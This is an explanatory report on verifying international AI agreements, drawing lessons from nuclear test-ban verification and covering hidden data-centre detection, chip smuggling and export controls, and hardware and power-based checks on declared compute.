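A second check can help almost as much. In the example with 1,000 checks, suppose inspectors retest every flagged party and act only when both results are positive. About 77 percent of those they accuse will then be guilty, but they will catch only 32 of the 50 cheats. The errors in the two checks must also be independent. Repeating the measurement with the same type of wave would not have corrected the mistake about Soviet geology, because every reading contained it. Seismologists made more progress by combining different types of wave. At the Nevada site, three methods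 with error factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 gave a combined factor of 1.33.

### Punishing parties that complied

The parties sometimes can't avoid the problem by ignoring doubtful alarms. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why, using a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it can fall either because a firm has overproduced or because customers are buying less.

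The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes this costly period of competition more likely. With the right trigger price and length of punishment, the two effects balance and every firm complies.

Since every firm complies, only weak demand sets off the punishment. The firms know this, but they must still punish one another, because if they excused low prices on the grounds that everyone complies, any firm could overproduce without risking punishment, and firms would stop complying.

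Green and Porter give an example with figures close to estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. In any normal week the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore spends about a fifth of its time punishing breaches that nobody committed. If the punishment were permanent, the agreement would last 40 weeks on average. In Gan's model, where a single finding starts a race, even rare false alarms could end the pause early.

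The cartel can't single out a suspect, whereas seismologists know which country set off an explosion. Under the test ban treaty, the parties could also consult before anyone responded, which gave them a chance to gather better evidence. The result still applies to any doubt that remains after consultation. The parties can reduce the harm from mistakes by using short, reversible punishments, such as a temporary halt to chip sales, but promising to excuse every ambiguous reading would weaken deterrence.

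### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site. Its preferred system, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside the one that held the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened gave the yield to within a factor of about 1.3.

In 1988 the two governments tried this in the Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Seismologists could also use the independently measured Soviet explosion to calibrate their own estimates for that site, including those of past tests. While the experiment was still being planned, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that a government that had been cheating was unlikely to offer such a chance for calibration.

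A new protocol followed in June 1990. According to FAS, it allowed on-site yield measurement for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for those planned to exceed 35, in addition to seismic monitoring. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it came into force in December. By then the Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test, so American inspectors never used the protocol on a Soviet explosion.

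On-site measurement may have been more useful politically than technically. Once seismologists had calibrated the Soviet site, they could expect to match CORRTEX's accuracy from a distance. CORRTEX also worked only on tests that the host country had announced, so it could not have detected a secret test somewhere else.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons completely but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while building a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at the institutes of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons.

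In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the strongest formal step they could take was to complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

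The two treaties differ in how easily breaches can be detected, as well as in their rules on inspection. Seismometers on other continents can detect a large nuclear test whether or not the tester cooperates, but a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory and gives off no comparable signal. Inspectors would have made the Soviet programme harder to run, but they might not have found all of it. Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, while United Nations inspectors were working in the country.

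### Why states refuse to be inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals often refuse inspections that would make cheating harder and agreements safer, because the openness needed to prove compliance would also expose them to attack.

In the model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. An agreement works only if monitoring is good enough to deter the first state from arming in secret, but doesn't reveal so much that the second state would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race. Suppose deterrence requires a 60 percent chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 40 percent chance of detection would reveal where to strike. Then no level of inspection works, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

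Without this conflict, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the parties can add inspections until cheating is no longer worthwhile. False alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may open itself to inspectors, comply and still be punished.

Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in several cases. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

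The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles shows how better inspection methods can help check compliance while protecting secrets. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They later settled on narrower access and a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing its design. CORRTEX had a similar advantage over chemical analysis of an explosion's debris, which could disclose details of the weapon.

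### What carries over to AI

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement could be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. States would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system that they could expand quickly. For nuclear tests, the Office of Technology Assessment similarly proposed that the parties begin with a limit they could already monitor, install instruments that could check a lower one, and reduce the limit as they gained experience.

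Parties to an AI agreement could likewise calibrate their instruments by carrying out training runs of known size in front of one another's inspectors. They would then learn how large the measurement errors were before anyone was accused of a breach.

Secrets may be harder to protect at a data centre than at a nuclear test site. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both military and civilian uses complicates arms control, since states want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. Unlike a test site, a data centre may serve millions of ordinary customers with the same chips that could train a forbidden model. It may also hold the model itself, which a rival could copy.

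A training run gives off a weaker physical signal than a nuclear test, too. It uses electricity and produces heat, but foreign instruments can't detect it as reliably as they detect the seismic waves from a test, and a developer can divide the work among several sites. The capability developers can get from a given number of FLOP also keeps growing, whereas a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.

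The treaty's tolerance for slight breaches is the hardest part to copy. The United States could overlook a 160-kiloton test because it knew roughly how much such a test would help a weapon designer. Nobody knows how much difference an extra 10 percent of compute would make near an unknown danger threshold. The seismologists were also confident partly because a country that regularly tested above the limit would eventually produce an unmistakable reading. An AI developer may need only one secret training run, in which case inspectors who misread it would have no second run to measure.

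## Finding undeclared AI chips

Before inspectors can check what a data centre is doing, they have to know that it exists. That can be difficult because a building full of AI chips gives off mostly heat, as do many other buildings. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, estimate that outsiders can detect such a building if it holds at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents and nobody is trying to hide it. If somebody is, the threshold could be as high as about 100,000.

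### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that somebody must monitor computing power wherever there is enough of it to break an agreement. The parties must therefore stop the owners of monitored chips from using them for forbidden work, make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a declared facility are doing, they can have them switched off as a last resort. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), requires this. Very few factories can make AI chips, so the parties can also halt production as a last resort if they can't track new ones. Neither measure works on a hidden site, because inspectors have to find the chips before they can have them switched off.

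Finding hidden chips is also the first task to become impossible as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. Inspectors check a known chip the same way whether a forbidden project needs 100,000 chips or 100, although they have many more owners to watch if it needs only 100. A hidden site of 100 chips, however, gives off a much weaker signal than one of 100,000 and resembles many more ordinary buildings. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on the misuse of monitored chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

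How long the parties have to search for undeclared chips depends on how well they track new ones. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, they need to search only once, when the agreement begins, and any hidden stock they miss cannot grow. If some new chips go to unmonitored sites, the parties have to keep searching.

### Counting the world's chips

One way to look for missing chips is to count all the chips manufacturers have sold and subtract those with known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures, which put the world total at 20.2 million chips. These seem to be H100-equivalents, not individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes Google's approximately 5 million H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of the total.

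Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the 20.2 million, and had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the specific companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

The share that Epoch AI had located was low partly because it was looking only for large sites, and it has since found many more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Epoch AI covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The largest of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than 100 times the size at which detection becomes difficult. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which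 could together hold a significant amount of compute.

Inspectors can know who owns AI chips without knowing where they are, or find the chips without knowing who is using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI often can't learn how much of a site each customer uses.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace much of the unattributed 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That remainder would be a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. But the world total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end. A 5 percent error in the total would amount to a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole remainder.

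A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold one two-thousandth of the world's stock, far too little to show up in such a count. The AI Futures Project expects its Plan A to account for 98.5 percent of the stock. Applied to a stock of this size, that would still leave about 300,000 H100-equivalents missing, enough for 30 such sites.

### What satellites can find

Epoch AI usually first hears of a data centre from a company, the press or a database, and then looks for it in satellite images. After *The New York Times* alerted its researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they already knew an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for a site that nobody has mentioned would start without such a tip.

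Outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Analysts can estimate the site's power from the number and size of its fans. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied about 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

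Cooling equipment largely determines the smallest site that satellites can find. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat from a building that needs to be only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cooling towers are rare on buildings of that size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning.

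The 10-megawatt limit is based on a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set the limit very precisely. The owners also weren't hiding these sites, and results on known data centres don't show how many factories the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

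Some large sites are hard to recognise even though nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as data centres pack more power into the same space.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can be fully confident that there is no deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that this range is very uncertain. Scher and Thiergart (2025) similarly judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000.

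Satellites detect buildings and heat, so as chips become more efficient, a site can do more computing without becoming easier to see. Scher and Thiergart cite a yearly improvement of about 1.6 times in computing speed per watt. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site with the latest chips could hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s after five years. An agreement that kept new chips out of hidden sites would prevent this, because the old chips would still use as much power as before.

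### What a site at the detection limit could do

Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on how much training a site of that size could do. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

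10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is three times the 10^25 FLOP above which EU law presumes a model poses a systemic risk. It may be an underestimate. Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. With 8-bit numbers, the same site could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

The table uses the 16-bit figure.

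| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | FLOP in 90 days | Time to perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Conspicuous | 3 × 10^26 | 9 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual for the size of the building | 3 × 10^25 | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like that of a hospital or hotel | 3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 3 × 10^23 | 25 years |

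Whether a detection limit is adequate depends on the agreement being enforced. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a stated size, with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would exceed the lowest cap in three days but need eight years to reach the highest.

A smaller site can do the same work if it runs for longer, but the longer run gives inspectors and informants more time to find the site. The owner could also divide the work among several sites, so the total number of hidden chips matters as well as the size of the largest hidden site.

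### Power records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data centre draws a large and nearly constant amount. An electricity company's records could therefore reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average estimated capacity of 75 megawatts.

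The number of sites inspectors must consider grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors wrongly suspected one innocent site in every hundred, they would have at most 13 false leads among the larger data centres but as many as 300 among all those above 0.1 megawatts. Including a million ordinary businesses with similar electricity use would add 10,000 more false leads. As with the nuclear test readings, nearly every alarm would then be false, even with a fairly accurate test.

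Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellite analysts missed 30 percent of hidden sites, analysts checking power records missed 40 percent, and the two kinds of error were independent, only 12 percent of sites would escape both. In practice, a state hiding a site would try to defeat both methods, so more would escape. The state can also refuse to hand over its power records, but other countries can photograph its territory from space without its permission.

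Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals can help confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider them unsuitable for searching a whole country. Intercepted communications are also a weak source of evidence, because the heaviest data traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre.

### Informants and intelligence services

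People can reveal a site that instruments miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects. It also recommends interviewing researchers and checking financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring. According to the paper, AI research will probably be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical evidence.

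*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres with the many specialised components they need besides chips. Inspectors could compare these records with satellite images and news reports, then visit suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden data centre whose operators kept strict secrecy.

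Informants are also more useful against large sites. Suppose each worker has a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project in any year, independently of the others. A project with 200 workers would have an 87 percent chance of being exposed within a year, compared with 18 percent for a project with 20. The chance may be far lower in a country that punishes informants severely. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years despite its huge staff.

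Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests, but a state that relies on secret sources may be unable to show its evidence to the other parties. It might then know of a breach but fail to persuade anyone else to punish it.

### Following chips from the factory

Because hidden chips are so hard to find, it is easier to prevent new ones from disappearing in the first place. Manufacturers make advanced AI chips in stages, and a handful of companies control each stage:

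- **Lithography.** Machines print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.
- **Fabrication.** TSMC in Taiwan turns the wafers into almost all of the world's advanced processors.
- **Memory.** AI processors need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers.
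- **Packaging.** Another plant joins the processor and memory into a single unit. TSMC dominates this stage as well.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the parties register every AI chip when it is made and track it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and would halt production at any factory they could not track. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* already estimates how many wafers and how much memory and packaging the main American chip designers use. Inspectors with access to the companies' own figures could compare component purchases with reported chip production. A designer that bought enough memory for 100,000 chips but reported making only 90,000 would have to explain the difference.

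Chip tracking keeps working as dangerous projects get smaller. A smaller project needs fewer stolen chips, but inspectors still follow each chip separately, so tracking does not suddenly fail below a certain size. A secret factory for advanced AI chips is not feasible at present. If simpler chips became dangerous, a state might be able to build a secret factory for them, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

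Registering chips early would cover most of the stock, because most AI chips are new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If that rate held steady, half of all the computing power ever sold would be less than nine months old, and nine tenths would be less than 30 months old. Governments that began registering chips 30 months before an agreement took effect would therefore have records for about nine tenths of the stock when it did. The unregistered tenth would be chips that already exist today, which is still enough for many hidden sites.

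The supply chain is less concentrated if China is outside the agreement. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI. China's output is small by American standards, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 78,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 and nearly eight times the detection limit. Inspectors could follow Huawei's chips from the factory only with China's cooperation.

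### American export controls

Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, the largest attempt so far to limit a rival's compute. The government tightened the controls in 2023. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but lifted that restriction in July.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3 percent of the world's.

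Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to include unnoticed smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

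The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both depend on weakly supported assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips, but says the share could be from 10 to 80 percent. It bases this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for nearly nine tenths of the 282,000, so the total would fall sharply if either were wrong.

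Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS (2025), a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

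### How smuggling came to light

Investigators found most of this smuggling through business records and people. In one of the two largest cases, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Super Micro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

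The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases may overlap. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that in December 2026 prosecutors charged another defendant in the Super Micro case, a Chinese national accused of concealing that some orders were for Megaspeed. Epoch AI had treated the cases as separate, so its list may count some chips twice.

Reporters found other cases by contacting sellers. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These numbers are small, but C4ADS argues that finding such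 deals in public records suggests a much larger trade. A state running a secret project would probably be more careful than a university to keep its purchases out of those records.

Reuters reported that American authorities have also placed location trackers in selected shipments of servers, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers*. The government has not confirmed the report.

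Such investigations often succeed too late to stop the chips. Epoch AI observes that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025, and they were still adding defendants more than a year and a half later. That delay may be acceptable in a criminal case, but it is longer than the 12-month response window in Gan's example of a pause between two states.

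Physical inspection also has limits when inspectors can't identify individual chips. According to The Korea Times, the alleged smugglers deceived American inspectors after the servers had left for China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes bills in Congress that would require chips to be able to verify their location. In existing methods, a chip answers a signal from a computer in a known place, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and suggest recognising each chip by the characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

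### How well the controls worked

If the export controls were meant to keep China well behind in AI compute, smuggling did not defeat that aim. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies legally owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, while five American companies owned more than 70 percent. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise the Chinese share to nearly 9 percent. But that would also be enough for 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, so controls that let through this many chips could not support an agreement in which a single such site was dangerous.

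An international agreement might work better than the American export controls. China never promised to help enforce those controls, and selling restricted chips is legal there. The controls also apply mainly when a chip is sold or moved, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the parties track each chip until it is installed. If China signed an agreement, its government would be obliged to shut down the market in smuggled chips. However, a government that intended to cheat could leave that market open or use it for its own project.

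### Using chips in another country

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling excludes this because American rules generally allowed it, with limits on who the customers were and what they did. A tracking system could correctly record every chip in such a data centre even while a foreign customer used the chips for work that an agreement prohibited.

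The US government has gradually extended its rules to remote use. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed some chip exports to China. Its conditions included requiring buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and limiting shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that administers the export controls, issued a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding them by renting chips in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with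 an ultimate parent company there. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies that operate there.

To enforce the rule, officials have to know who is renting the chips, who ultimately owns that customer and how much compute it uses. This information has to come from the data centre's own records or from checks on the work its chips are doing, because satellite images and chip registers can't supply it.

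## Checking what declared data centres are used for

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a model and answering users' requests use the same basic arithmetic, often on the same machines. Inspectors could tell which work was being done by reading all the code, but that would expose the owner's commercial and military secrets. Most proposals therefore aim to let inspectors check whether the work was allowed without seeing the work itself.

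An operator can cheat in a declared facility by misreporting some of the work or leaving it out of the records. It might also record a forbidden run accurately and hope that nobody notices. Inspectors therefore have to check that the recorded work took place, that it was allowed, and that it accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification that could do this, each using a different source of evidence.

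| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that the chips keep of their own work | The operator or manufacturer may have tampered with the chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The fastest connections are very hard to tap |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with re-running some of the work | Measurements are imprecise |
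| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Staff answers to inspectors' questions | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other parties can't easily check the evidence |

Several layers of checks are harder to defeat than one. For example, an operator that wanted to tamper with its chips would need help from engineers, any of whom might report the tampering. But an operator that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point, so a strong check of the records achieves little if the operator can easily keep work out of them.

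### Records kept by the chips

The first layer depends on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software. When loading a job, the operator would have to state whether it was training or inference, and where in the chip's memory the model and data would sit. The approved software would check this statement against what the code did, then produce a certificate signed with a secret key stored in the chip. A counter that nobody could reset would show how many certificates the chip had issued, so the operator could not delete one without being noticed.

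Some AI chips also offer confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Inspectors could use it to test a model without being able to copy it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Chip makers designed these features mainly to protect cloud customers' data, but a state that wanted to cheat would own the chips and could open them up. Baker and colleagues call the security record mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

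*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, argues that protection against tampering does not have to be perfect. A state laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but altering thousands would be impractical, and inspectors who examined a sample might find the marks left by tampering. A weakness secretly added during design or manufacture is more dangerous because every chip would contain it.

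### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The parties could put a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure, so that they wouldn't have to trust the AI chip itself. Researchers call this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The second processor could count the AI chip's operations, compare the AI chip's memory with the declared work and control which other chips it exchanged data with. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the AI chip.

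*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Building the same functions into the AI chips themselves might take three to five years. If the protection held, the rules would apply wherever the chip was used, even at a site inspectors had not found.

Such hardware could also enforce an agreement directly. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip needs a regularly renewed licence and drops to 1 percent of its normal performance without one. Whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Requiring several governments to approve each decision might make this more acceptable, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

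### Limiting and sampling network traffic

The thousands of chips in a large training run must keep exchanging updates to the model, whereas a small group of chips can answer text requests by itself. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that an operator divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the updates needed for training. Inspectors would examine the cables and switches and install cameras to make sure nobody changed them, without reading the code.

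Limiting connection speeds could be one of the quickest methods to introduce, although it would interfere with services that handle images or video. The greater difficulty is that developers are learning to train models with less communication between computers. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can produce models that match the leading ones. If they can, slow connections will no longer prevent a large training run.

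Network taps would record the traffic instead of restricting it. A connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only random samples. Connections between individual chips can be ten times faster, and tapping them would require manufacturers to redesign cutting-edge hardware. Baker and colleagues also say that nobody has worked out how to confirm from such data that the chips ran only the declared program.

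*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the recorded traffic while keeping it secret. Networking equipment would compute a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data passing through it. The code does not reveal the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code. The operator would bring the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code, test whether the work was allowed and release only the result of that test.

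### Measuring power

During training, the chips calculate, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less, and repeat this cycle about once a second. A power meter outside the operator's control can detect this pattern.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. When the operator was not hiding anything, five minutes of power readings, taken twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96 percent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

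They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle by an extreme amount. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, hiding the rhythm also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. If the same were true of large runs, one that normally took 90 days would take about six to eleven months on the same chips.

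A real data centre may be less orderly than the simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm. The simulation also focuses on whether a facility's main job, which uses 90 percent of the computing power, is training. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest in either case, and the method treats them as normal background. It is therefore suited to catching an operator that uses most of a facility for a forbidden run, but it may miss one that uses only a few percent.

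Sensors on individual chips could find smaller jobs. In two 2026 experiments, programs learned from examples to tell training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's program recognised training with 97 percent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari's with 98 percent. Detection fell as low as 48 and 43 percent respectively against some disguises that were not among the examples, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised their figure to at least 98 percent.

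In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach, which Scher and Thiergart had suggested, and gave the detection program recordings of permitted work only. The program flagged anything that looked different. The recordings came from a current probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary requests. The program found all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

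At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. But the rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore brief alarms, since a large forbidden run would last for weeks. Still, the experiment used one chip and a tiny model of 168 million parameters, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector.

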